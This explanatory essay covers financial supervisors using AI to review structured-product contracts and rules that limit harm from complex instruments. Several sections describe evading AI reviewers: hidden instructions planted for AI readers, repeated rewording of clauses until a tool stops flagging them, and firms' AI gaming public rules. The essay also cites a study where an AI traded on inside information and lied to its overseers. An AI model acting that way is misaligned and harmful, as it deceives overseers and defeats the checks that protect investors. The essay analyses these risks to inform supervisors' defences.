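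Other plans are at an earlier stage. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is considering using AI agents, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026). Its head, Nikhil Rathi, said in a draft speech in October that the agents could help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, while specialists kept the difficult judgments. The executive directors of the European Union's securities markets and anti-money-laundering authorities have described their ambitions for AI and the obstacles, according to Paperjam's *L’IA bouscule à son tour les régulateurs financiers européens*. Supervisors quoted in Central Banking's *AI ‘toys’ must be properly embedded, supervisors say* (2026) want such tools to rest on sound data and governance.

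Banks are adopting AI faster. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI. No supervisor appears to have published how often its tools miss a harmful clause, the most important figure for judging whether those tools can replace a human reader. The legal benchmarks covered earlier are the nearest substitute, and even the best models tested on them miss something in most documents.

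### What a small error rate does to 48,000 notes

Some invented figures show both the appeal of AI reading and its main weakness. Suppose a tool reads the roughly 48,000 notes that banks register in a year, and 1% of them, or 480, contain a clause that a supervisor would want to act on. The tool catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless notes. Then:

- harmful notes flagged = 95% of 480 = 456;
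- harmless notes flagged = 5% of 47,520 = 2,376;
- harmful notes missed = 24.

People would have 2,832 notes to read instead of 48,000. At eight hours each, that would take about 14 full-time reviewers instead of 240. Even a mediocre tool would greatly help an agency that now reads only a selection, since that selection probably misses most of the 480.

The 24 misses may cluster in notes that share a template. Banks make many notes from one template, so if the tool misreads a clause in a template, it will probably miss that clause in every note that contains it. A human reader's attention varies from day to day, so someone who misses the clause in one note may catch it in another. If people read every new template themselves, they would guard against the worst of these repeated errors, and the tool could then look for notes that depart from the template.

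### Does a human in the loop still help?

The usual safeguard is a *human in the loop*, a person who reviews the AI's output before anyone acts on it. Some regulators now doubt its value. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggested that keeping someone accountable for the outcome matters more. The doubt applies to supervisors' own tools as much as to banks'.

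In the example, a person who reviews only the flagged notes never sees the 24 misses. Signing off all 48,000 results at five minutes each would take one person 4,000 hours, or two and a half working years, and five minutes is only long enough to read the AI's summary, not the note itself. Since about five in six flags are false alarms, reviewers may also get into the habit of dismissing them.

An official who is accountable for the result has a reason to choose the tool carefully, but may still not know about a clause the tool missed. People are also needed for decisions that the regulator must justify. An agency that blocks a sale has to give reasons that a court can examine, rather than an AI system's score.

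Human time is probably better spent testing the tool than approving its output. Reading 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged notes would give only about a 40% chance of finding any of the 24. Planting errors takes less work. An examiner adds a harmful clause to each of 200 harmless notes and counts how many the tool catches. If it catches 190, its true catch rate for such clauses is probably between 92% and 98%. Like a proof, the test covers only the kinds of clause the examiner thought of.

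### When the writer and the reader share a model

A supervisor's tool is most useful when it catches faults that the bank's checks missed. Suppose 1,000 contracts each contain one fault, and the bank's AI and the supervisor's AI each miss 5% of faults. Two or three faults get past both if their misses are unrelated, but 50 do if both run on the same model and miss the same faults.

Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics expects the second case to be common. In his teaching slides, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that authorities can't afford to build leading models, so most will use the same few as the firms they oversee. Models that anyone can download don't help much, because developers train them on much the same data. The one exception he names among authorities is the Bank of Korea, which runs its own platform on a domestic model. He adds that when every institution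 reports the same picture, officials will take the agreement as evidence that the picture is right. The rating agencies' similar models did the same kind of damage before 2008.

Danielsson does not report how much the models' mistakes overlap when they read contracts. A supervisor could measure this by planting faults in a set of contracts, giving the same set to several models, and counting the faults that all of them miss.

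### Text written for the AI reader

Some writers will try to mislead the tool. The crude method is to hide an instruction in the document, such as in white text on a white page. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. A supervisor can catch much of this by extracting all the text and searching for anything a human reader wouldn't see. A hidden instruction in a securities filing would also be strong evidence of intent to mislead.

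A drafter with access to the supervisor's tool, or to a similar model, has a quieter method. The drafter can reword a clause, check whether the model flags it, and try again. If each rewording has an independent 5% chance of getting through:

- chance that at least one of 50 versions gets through = 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = about 92%.

The final clause contains no hidden text, and it may be legal. A bank can set up the same search without intending to deceive anyone, by telling its AI to revise a document until the compliance tool stops flagging it. Supervisors can make this search harder by keeping their tools private, using several different models and changing them often. Running the contract as a program is a stronger defence, because rewording a clause doesn't change the payments it requires.

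### Can officials judge the answer?

An agency that buys its tools may come to rely on the seller's claims about how well they work. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, in a policy note based on a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific advisers, compare this with the years before 2008, when authorities relied on the industry's assurances about complex derivatives. They want supervisors to develop their own AI infrastructure and share the cost across countries. They also warn that supervisors with conventional tools will be "blind to emerging risks" in firms that use advanced AI, so refusing to adopt AI is also risky.

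Officials don't need to understand the AI if they can check what it produces. They can check an answer that quotes the clause, gives a set of index levels and calculates the buyer's loss, but not a bare answer such as "high risk". The AI could also translate the contract's prose into a short program, which staff would test against the examples of possible payments that banks usually print in a note's documents.

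Tests should use values at the edges of the formula, where a small slip changes the payment most. The JPMorgan note repays in full if the weakest index finishes at 70% of its starting level *or more*. If the AI wrote "more than 70%", the program would match the document at 69% and 71% but be wrong by $300 at exactly 70%.

### Optimising against the rulebook

Better reading helps only if the risk appears in the contracts and reports. Danielsson worries more that firms' AI systems will arrange the firms' business so that the reports look safe. Banking rules are public and change slowly, which makes them an unusually good target for a program that searches for the most profitable way to comply. He calls this "adversarial compliance" because the most damaging examples stay within the law.

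Suppose a supervisor tests banks against a 20% fall in house prices, and one bank's AI finds that the bank can sell insurance that pays out only if prices fall by more than 21%. The bank earns premiums and shows no loss on those contracts in the test, but it could fail if prices fell by 22%. If several banks use similar AI, they may all sell insurance with the same threshold.

Danielsson adds that fines, prison and lost bonuses don't deter an AI system. He cites a controlled study by Scheurer and colleagues in which an AI told to obey securities law and maximise profit traded on inside information, then lied to its overseers. But fines and prison still deter the managers who decide what the AI may do, so the law keeps some of its effect. In his slides, Danielsson argues from incentives and reports no bank that has gamed a stress test in this way.

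Machine-readable contracts would weaken the strategy. A supervisor who could run a bank's contracts could test falls of 15%, 22% and 30% without announcing them in advance. The tests would reveal the insurance immediately, and the AI that wrote the bank's report could not influence the results.

Danielsson doubts that any amount of data would be enough, because crises tend to start where nobody is looking. He also expects AI to be least reliable in a crisis, since rare events leave few examples to learn from. By then, years of good results in calm markets will have increased trust in the tools. Executable contracts help with part of this problem, because they define what a note pays after a 60% fall as exactly as what it pays on a normal day, but how people and other AI systems would behave after such a fall is still a guess.

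### The agentic regulator

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose to meet firms' AI with AI at every level. Their design has four layers:

- modules beside each AI model that can restrict or isolate it within milliseconds;
- systems in each firm that combine those modules' data and enforce the firm's policies;
- agents run by regulators that look for dangerous patterns across firms, using anonymised data;
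- checks by independent auditors.

Nobody has built or tested the whole system. According to the summary, a case study shows the layers isolating harmful behaviour in real time, but the case study only describes where existing techniques might fit. Those techniques come from earlier simulations of spoofing, the tactic Sarao used. In one, a model that generated orders learned to spoof and to disguise it as ordinary trading. When researchers trained it against a second model that tried to detect spoofing, it ended up trading without spoofing. In another, feedback during training greatly reduced spoofing by a program whose only objective was profit.

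These results support the lowest layer, in simulated markets and for a kind of misconduct that researchers already knew how to describe. They don't show that a regulator's agent could spot an unfamiliar danger across hundreds of firms, and none of the tests involved contracts. Supervisors of contracts most need the third layer, which would add up exposures that no single firm can see. Anonymised data would let it detect that many notes share a barrier, but staff would need another way to identify the dealers who have to sell.

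The design would also let regulators send compulsory updates to every firm's controls. That could stop a known abuse within hours, but a mistaken update would spread just as fast. Kurshan and colleagues recommend varied and overlapping modules so that one failure doesn't disable everything. This would help only if the modules' developers didn't all rely on the same model.

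## Which rules work when nobody reads every contract?

Some rules can limit the harm from a contract that neither an official nor a machine has understood, much as a trading halt works whatever made the price fall. For instruments that people hold for months or years, governments have used or considered several other kinds of rule, and each requires the regulator to know something different:

| Rule | What the regulator has to know |
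|---|---|
| Limits on complexity | The features of each payoff formula |
| Approval before sale | Who will use the instrument, and what for |
| Rewards for standard contracts | Whether a contract matches a common type |
| Capital, margin and leverage limits | How much each firm owns, owes and has promised to pay |
| Seller liability | What buyers understood when they bought |

A bank could use an AI system to search for the cheapest way to satisfy the wording of any of these rules, as researchers have already done with tax law. Some of the rules would still prevent a good deal of harm.

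### Belgium counts mechanisms

Structured products were a large part of Belgian savings in 2010, with about €85 billion outstanding, compared with €200 billion in regulated savings accounts. In 2011 the Financial Services and Markets Authority (FSMA), which oversees financial products in Belgium, asked banks, insurers and brokers to stop selling "particularly complex" ones to ordinary investors. FSMA's *Moratoire sur la commercialisation de produits structurés particulièrement complexes* (2011) sets out four tests, and a product that fails any of them is too complex:

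- Buyers can follow the underlying shares, index or interest rate in the press or online.
- The strategy avoids certain features, such as a temporary "teaser" rate or a large change in payment after a tiny change in the index.
- The payoff formula has no more than three mechanisms.
- The seller discloses all costs, names the issuer and publishes the product's market value at least every three months.

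A mechanism is any calculation on the performance of the underlying asset, except for a few that the FSMA considers helpful to the client. The FSMA's *Technical questions relating to the provisions of the moratorium* (2011) lists the exceptions, which include a guaranteed minimum payment, a feature that locks in past gains, and averaging over a period. Multipliers and "best of" features count as mechanisms. A product that guarantees the buyer's money back and pays twice an index's average rise, up to a cap, has at least two mechanisms, the doubling and the cap.

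France's market regulator had adopted a similar rule a year earlier. AMF (2010) includes an annex that counts the mechanisms in the most common structures, so a bank can often look up the number.

### The JPMorgan note in Brussels

The JPMorgan note would probably pass the first Belgian test, because its three indices are well-known benchmarks. It would fail the second in two ways:

- The buyer can gain at most 36 × $8.4167, or about $303 for each $1,000, but can lose the whole $1,000. The FSMA requires a buyer who bears losses to share in gains at least as much.
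- If the weakest index finishes at 69.9% instead of 70%, the buyer is about $309 worse off, counting the lost final interest payment. That is 31% of the amount invested, and the FSMA's limit for a marginal change is 10%.

Staff would not need to count mechanisms or estimate how likely the three indices are to fall together. The main attraction of such a rule is that it replaces a difficult forecast with a checklist. But the checklist doesn't measure risk, and the FSMA warns that a product that passes can still be risky.

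An AI system could look for designs that only just pass. The FSMA gives the example of a five-year product that guarantees the buyer's capital and pays 5% a year, or only 1% if the index falls below its starting level. This product fails because a tiny fall in the index costs the buyer 20% of the amount invested over five years. A designer could replace the single drop with four smaller ones, each taking one point off the annual rate, at index levels from just below the start to just below 97% of it. Each drop would cost the buyer 5% of the amount invested over the five years, which is within the limit, but an index fall of a little over 3% would still cost the full 20%.

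Officials could object that the staircase adds mechanisms, or that it breaks the spirit of the moratorium, since the FSMA asks sellers to respect both its letter and its spirit. Even if they allowed the design, the buyer would lose only interest, because the capital guarantee would remain.

### What the moratorium changed

According to SRP, the FSMA blocked 16 of the 39 products with new features that it examined in 2018, 10 of 35 in 2019, 12 of 38 in 2020 and five of 16 in 2022. In 2023 it blocked none. A spokesperson told SRP that sellers had become good at counting mechanisms, so they sent fewer products for analysis.

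The rule has therefore moved much of the work from the regulator to the banks. This matters because the FSMA had 375 employees at the end of 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), and also oversees funds, pensions and advertising. It promises an answer within five working days of receiving complete information. If AI multiplied the 39 new designs of 2018 by 20, staff would receive 780 a year, or about three every working day. A small team could probably check that many designs against a list, but not analyze each one fully.

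The Belgian market has also become simpler. FSMA's *Market trends and supervision of banking products* (2025) counts 203 structured products on offer in 2020 and 64 in 2024. The money invested fell much less, from €2.87 billion to €2.44 billion, so the average product grew from about €14 million to €38 million. Supervisors had fewer and larger products to examine, whereas lower design costs would produce more and smaller ones.

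The moratorium was not the only cause of the improvement. Interest rates rose from 2022, which let banks offer attractive products with a full capital guarantee. In 2024 more than 98% of the money invested went into such products. FSMA (2026) reports that their share fell to 88% in 2025 and that baskets of shares became the most common underlying asset again. Sales that year were the highest since 2016, according to SRP's *Belgium Q4 2025 record volumes driven by fixed income galore*. The FSMA's figures don't show whether buyers earned more than they would have without the moratorium.

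### Where the complexity went

Banks found one way round the limit by creating their own indices. A rule counts as a mechanism if it is in the payoff formula, but a bank can instead put it in the calculation of an index, where a buyer may never see it. For example, an index might hold fewer shares when prices become volatile and subtract a fixed amount each year. The payoff could then be defined simply as the rise in the index.

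The FSMA closed part of this gap within four months of the moratorium's start by applying the limit of three to the calculations inside a bank's own index. But such indices were still often the reason for the 12 refusals in 2020, and all five products that the FSMA blocked in 2022 used them. In October 2023 the FSMA added that banks should sell products with complex underlying assets only to investors with a high level of financial knowledge. Its list of questions and answers has grown from 25 entries to 36, which suggests that even a simple count requires a lot of upkeep.

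The second gap is for wealthier clients. A seller may exempt clients who hold more than €500,000 with it, but only for the money above that amount. A client with €650,000 could put up to €150,000 into the JPMorgan note, with a warning at the top of the first page that it is particularly complex. By early 2024 sellers had used this exemption for 3,224 of the 6,586 products launched since 2011, or 49%. Products outside the moratorium brought in only 5.5% of the money in the first quarter of 2024, so many of them are probably small and tailored, the kind that AI makes cheaper to design. FSMA's *Liste des distributeurs qui ont adhéré volontairement au moratoire* (2026) shows that some banks, such as Argenta, have chosen not to use the exemption.

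Investors have also put money into products that the definition leaves out. A *callable* bond pays a fixed rate but lets the bank repay early on set dates, which it will tend to do when rates have fallen and the buyer can't reinvest at as good a rate. The FSMA doesn't class these bonds as structured products because no index or share determines the payment. In 2024 they raised €2.5 billion, slightly more than all structured products combined. They are much easier to understand than a worst-of note, so this shift probably did little harm, but it shows how quickly sales can grow in products just outside a definition.

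### The industry's objections

In 2011, Ali collected bankers' reactions in *Belgium's moratorium on retail structured products dissected*. Vincent Delfosse of Deutsche Bank in Brussels said the main problem was that the moratorium tested for complexity instead of risk. A product that guarantees the buyer's capital can still fail the test, while the rule doesn't cover ordinary shares, which can lose all their value. Others expected less innovation and more paperwork. The FSMA first called the products it wanted to stop "unnecessarily complex", but changed the wording after firms complained of the stigma.

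The next year, Tom Van Dyck of the law firm Liedekerke raised a different problem in GlobalCapital's *SFOA*. He said that firms had given the regulator a "blank check" by signing up to a voluntary ban, because the regulator no longer had a reason to write final rules. He also said that the guidance could vary from one issuer to another. The moratorium was meant to last only until a proper regulation replaced it, but it is still in force 15 years later. The only penalty for breaking it is removal from a public list of participating firms.

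Informal guidance is useful when firms can search for loopholes, because the FSMA can change an answer on its website faster than a parliament can amend a law. But an official who can reinterpret a rule at will can also treat firms unequally, and a bank that disagrees has little to appeal against.

### Asking permission first

Posner and Weyl (2013), in *An FDA for Financial Innovation*, propose a much stronger check than Belgium's. Just as new medicines need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), new financial instruments would need approval from a similar agency before anyone could sell them. The agency would approve an instrument only if people seemed likely to use it more for insurance than for gambling.

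An airline that buys oil futures reduces a risk it already has, while two hedge funds that bet against each other on the oil price create a risk that neither had before. Posner and Weyl base their test on an old legal rule that stops people from buying fire insurance on a neighbour's house. Until 2000, American futures exchanges had to meet a milder version of the test by showing that businesses would use a new contract for hedging or for setting prices.

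The agency would need to predict who would use an instrument, which its terms don't show. Credit default swaps would have been hard to judge. When banks developed them in the 1990s, they could truthfully say that lenders needed insurance against default, but AIG later used the same kind of contract to insure $80 billion of CDOs. An agency could approve an instrument for modest use and find ten years later that it had become dangerous because of the amount outstanding.

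Trials would help less than they do in medicine. A trial of AAA-rated CDOs between 2003 and 2006 would have found almost no losses, because house prices were still rising.

Delay also has a cost. Suppose firms propose 100 new instruments, of which 95 are useful and each worth $2 million a year to its users. A one-year review costs those users $190 million. If the review stops the other five, they would have had to cause an average of at least $38 million of harm each to justify the wait. A single instrument like the CDO-squared could easily cause more than that, but most bad retail notes would not. Officials may also be too cautious, because the public blames them for a disaster they approved and rarely hears about a useful product they turned down.

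An AI system could write a convincing hedging story for any product, so the agency would need evidence from likely users. The system could also rebuild a forbidden payoff from approved parts. For example, an investor could buy an option that pays $1 for every point an index finishes above 69 and sell one that pays $1 for every point above 70. Together, they pay nothing if the index finishes at 69 or below and $1 if it finishes at 70 or above. Thirty such pairs would pay $30 at 70 or above and nothing at 69 or below, almost the same cliff as in the JPMorgan note. To prevent this, the agency would have to require approval for packages as well as parts.

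Approval in advance has one clear advantage over self-certification when applications are easy to produce. A bank that floods the agency with applications has to wait longer for approval of its own products, and the agency can charge a fee for each application.

Britain can act after a product's launch instead. *Supervisory measures on product intervention and positions*, part of its financial markets law, lets the Financial Conduct Authority ban or restrict a product, normally with at least a month's notice. In urgent cases it can impose a ban or restriction immediately, for up to three months. The factors it weighs include "the complexity of the performance calculation". This power avoids delaying useful products, but the first buyers of a harmful product can be hurt before the regulator acts.

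### Rewards for ordinary contracts

After 2008, governments tried to make derivatives more alike. Leaders of the G20 group of large economies agreed in 2009 that standard derivatives should go through *central clearing*, that firms should report all their derivatives to data repositories, and that contracts outside clearing should carry higher capital requirements.

In central clearing, a company called a clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. Suppose bank A owes B $100 million, B owes C $100 million, and C owes A $90 million. If the banks settled each debt separately, they would pay a total of $290 million. With a clearing house, A pays it $10 million, C receives $10 million, and B neither pays nor receives anything. But if B's contract with C has unusual terms that the clearing house won't accept, B still owes C the full $100 million, and C is in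 danger if B fails.

When Lehman Brothers collapsed, the London clearing house LCH closed out Lehman's $9 trillion portfolio of interest-rate swaps, more than 66,000 trades, and covered the losses with collateral Lehman had already provided. LCH didn't need to investigate each contract, because the swaps followed standard terms and other banks could take them over.

Standard contracts also need less *margin*, the security that each side hands over against possible losses. International rules for uncleared derivatives require enough to cover a severe ten-day price move, while American rules for most cleared financial swaps require enough for at least five days. Typical price moves grow with the square root of time, so a firm must post roughly 41% more margin for the same risk if a contract isn't cleared. A regulator can apply the higher requirement without understanding an odd clause, because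 it only has to know that a clearing house won't accept the contract.

Clearing houses now handle roughly three-quarters of interest-rate derivatives, by face value, but only a small share of currency derivatives. Options on baskets of shares, such as those inside worst-of notes, are still mostly traded privately. Companies hedging ordinary business risks with derivatives can also stay out of clearing, because they often need dates or amounts that standard contracts don't offer.

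Even simple contracts can do damage when they fall outside a reporting system. The investment firm Archegos used private swaps with several banks to bet on the shares of a few companies. Each bank knew about its own swaps but not the others', and the banks together lost more than $10 billion when Archegos collapsed in March 2021. American rules for reporting swaps on individual shares did not take effect until that November.

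A bank's AI could add a harmless-looking clause to make a standard swap ineligible for clearing. The margin surcharge makes that expensive, so the AI would more likely design the contract to fit a different category with lighter rules. The exchange operator ICE did this without AI in October 2012, when it turned its energy swaps into futures just as new swap rules took effect. Regulators lost little oversight, since futures are cleared and visible to them.

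Clearing also concentrates risk. In 2018 a single Norwegian electricity trader defaulted at Nasdaq's clearing house in Stockholm, and the loss used up nearly two-thirds of the fund that members had set aside to cover defaults. A clearing house must estimate how far prices might move, so supervisors still need to examine its models closely, but they have a few dozen models to check instead of millions of contracts.

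### The dog and the frisbee

Capital rules are even further removed from the individual contract. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses before its lenders lose anything. International rules first set the required amount using *risk weights*, which demand less capital for safer assets, and these rules became very detailed. In *The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech, Haldane and Madouros (2012) point out that the first Basel agreement of 1988 ran to 30 pages and the third to 616. A large bank needed a handful of calculations to work out its capital under the first agreement, and several million by 2012.

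A dog catches a frisbee by running so that its angle of gaze to the frisbee stays roughly constant, without solving equations for wind and spin. In "The Dog and the Frisbee", Haldane and Madouros argue that simple rules can also do better in finance, because crises are rare and a complicated model has too few of them to learn from.

Among about 100 of the world's largest banks, the risk-weighted capital ratio before the 2008 crisis did little to separate those that later failed from those that survived. The *leverage ratio*, which divides capital by total assets without weighting them by risk, separated them much better.

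The losses on mortgage securities help to explain why. Before the crisis, American rules gave AAA mortgage securities a risk weight of 20%. For a bank with $50 billion of them:

- risk-weighted requirement = 8% × 20% × $50 billion = $0.8 billion;
- leverage requirement at 3% = 3% × $50 billion = $1.5 billion.

At the 2.3% average loss that Ospina and Uhlig found on such securities, the loss would be $1.15 billion. That is more than the first requirement but less than the second, even though the leverage rule treats mortgage securities like any other asset.

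There are good replies to this, starting with the small sample of a hundred banks in one crisis. Many of those banks had faced no binding leverage limit, so they had little reason to manipulate their leverage ratios, but they had spent years reducing their risk-weighted requirements. A measure that predicts failure well may stop doing so once regulators make it a target. American commercial banks had a leverage limit before 2008, and Citigroup still needed rescuing, partly because it had kept so many assets in separate vehicles.

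A leverage limit also treats a government bond like a risky loan, which encourages a bank to hold the loan. In 2025 American regulators eased the limit for the largest banks because it discouraged them from trading government bonds. Most countries now use both measures, so that each limits how far banks can exploit the other.

Firms can manipulate even a simple ratio. In mid-2008 Lehman moved about $50 billion of assets off its balance sheet for a few days around the end of the quarter. Lehman's bankruptcy examiner found that this cut the firm's reported net leverage from 13.9 to 12.1. American rules now average a large bank's assets over every day of the quarter, which makes that trick much harder.

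An AI system would probably look for promises that hardly count as assets. International leverage rules count credit insurance that a bank has sold at close to its full face value. An option on a house-price index can count for little or nothing, because once the buyer has paid for the option, the buyer owes the bank nothing more. A bank could therefore sell such options as protection against a housing crash without needing much more capital under the leverage rules. Stress tests and the separate rules for trading risk might catch the risk.

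A capital requirement can't guarantee safety even when it counts every exposure. A 3 per cent requirement on AIG's $80 billion of CDO swaps would have been $2.4 billion, far less than the $85 billion that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent the company. But AIG would have had to find that money before selling the swaps, which would have made them less profitable and might have led it to sell fewer.

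Similar limits can protect savers. In 2018 the European Union's markets regulator restricted *contracts for difference*, which let people bet on a price with borrowed money. It capped bets at 2 to 30 times the customer's own money, depending on the asset, and barred firms from demanding more than the customer had in the account. A customer who completely misunderstood the contract could still lose everything in the account, but no longer end up in debt to the firm.

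### Making the seller explain

Courts can also let sellers design contracts freely but make them pay damages if the buyer didn't understand what they were buying. Germany's highest civil court did this in 2011, in a case between Deutsche Bank and Ille, a family firm that supplied washroom products. Ille had bought a swap whose payments depended on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The swap had a notional amount of €2 million and a negative value to Ille of about €80,000 on the day it signed, which the bank had not disclosed. The court ruled that the bank had to ensure the client understood the risk essentially as well as the bank did, and awarded Ille €541,074.

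Under that standard, a complex product that takes a week to explain is expensive to sell safely, and the regulator doesn't need a list of forbidden features. But a lawsuit comes after the loss, and few people with a small note will go to court over a hidden markup of a few hundred dollars.

A regulator can put the same burden on sellers earlier. The FSMA asked insurers with the most expensive products in Belgium to show that customers got value for money, and completed 185 analyses in 2025. Of the 165 life insurance investment options it reviewed, insurers withdrew 38 and cut the costs of 98. Only 14 were satisfactory without changes, and the other 15 fell under another country's authority. We can't infer much about the whole market from these results because the FSMA had chosen expensive products, but they suggest that many sellers can't justify their prices when asked.

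Documents are less useful for checking whether sellers explain their products properly. When FSMA staff and hired testers posed as customers in 2024, advisers often failed to mention essential features and costs of savings and investment insurance. Some gave advice before completing the computerised procedure meant to test whether a product suited the client, so the procedure's warnings came too late.

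AI would make it easy for a seller to appear to have explained a product. A bank could send every buyer a clear personal summary, record that the buyer opened it, and have a chatbot coach the buyer through a quiz. A regulator could instead test whether buyers understand, by asking 100 recent buyers of the JPMorgan note what they would get back for each $1,000 if two indices had doubled and the third had finished at 69.9% of its starting level. If most of them don't answer $699, the bank's records are poor evidence that they understood. A seller that had to pass this test would have a reason to use AI to write summaries that buyers understand.

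Liability covers only harm to the buyer. If dealers in products tied to Nvidia all had to sell shares at the same barrier price, other shareholders would lose money and have no contract to sue over. Protection against such losses has to come from the dealers' capital and margin, and from a supervisor who can total the dealers' exposure at each barrier.
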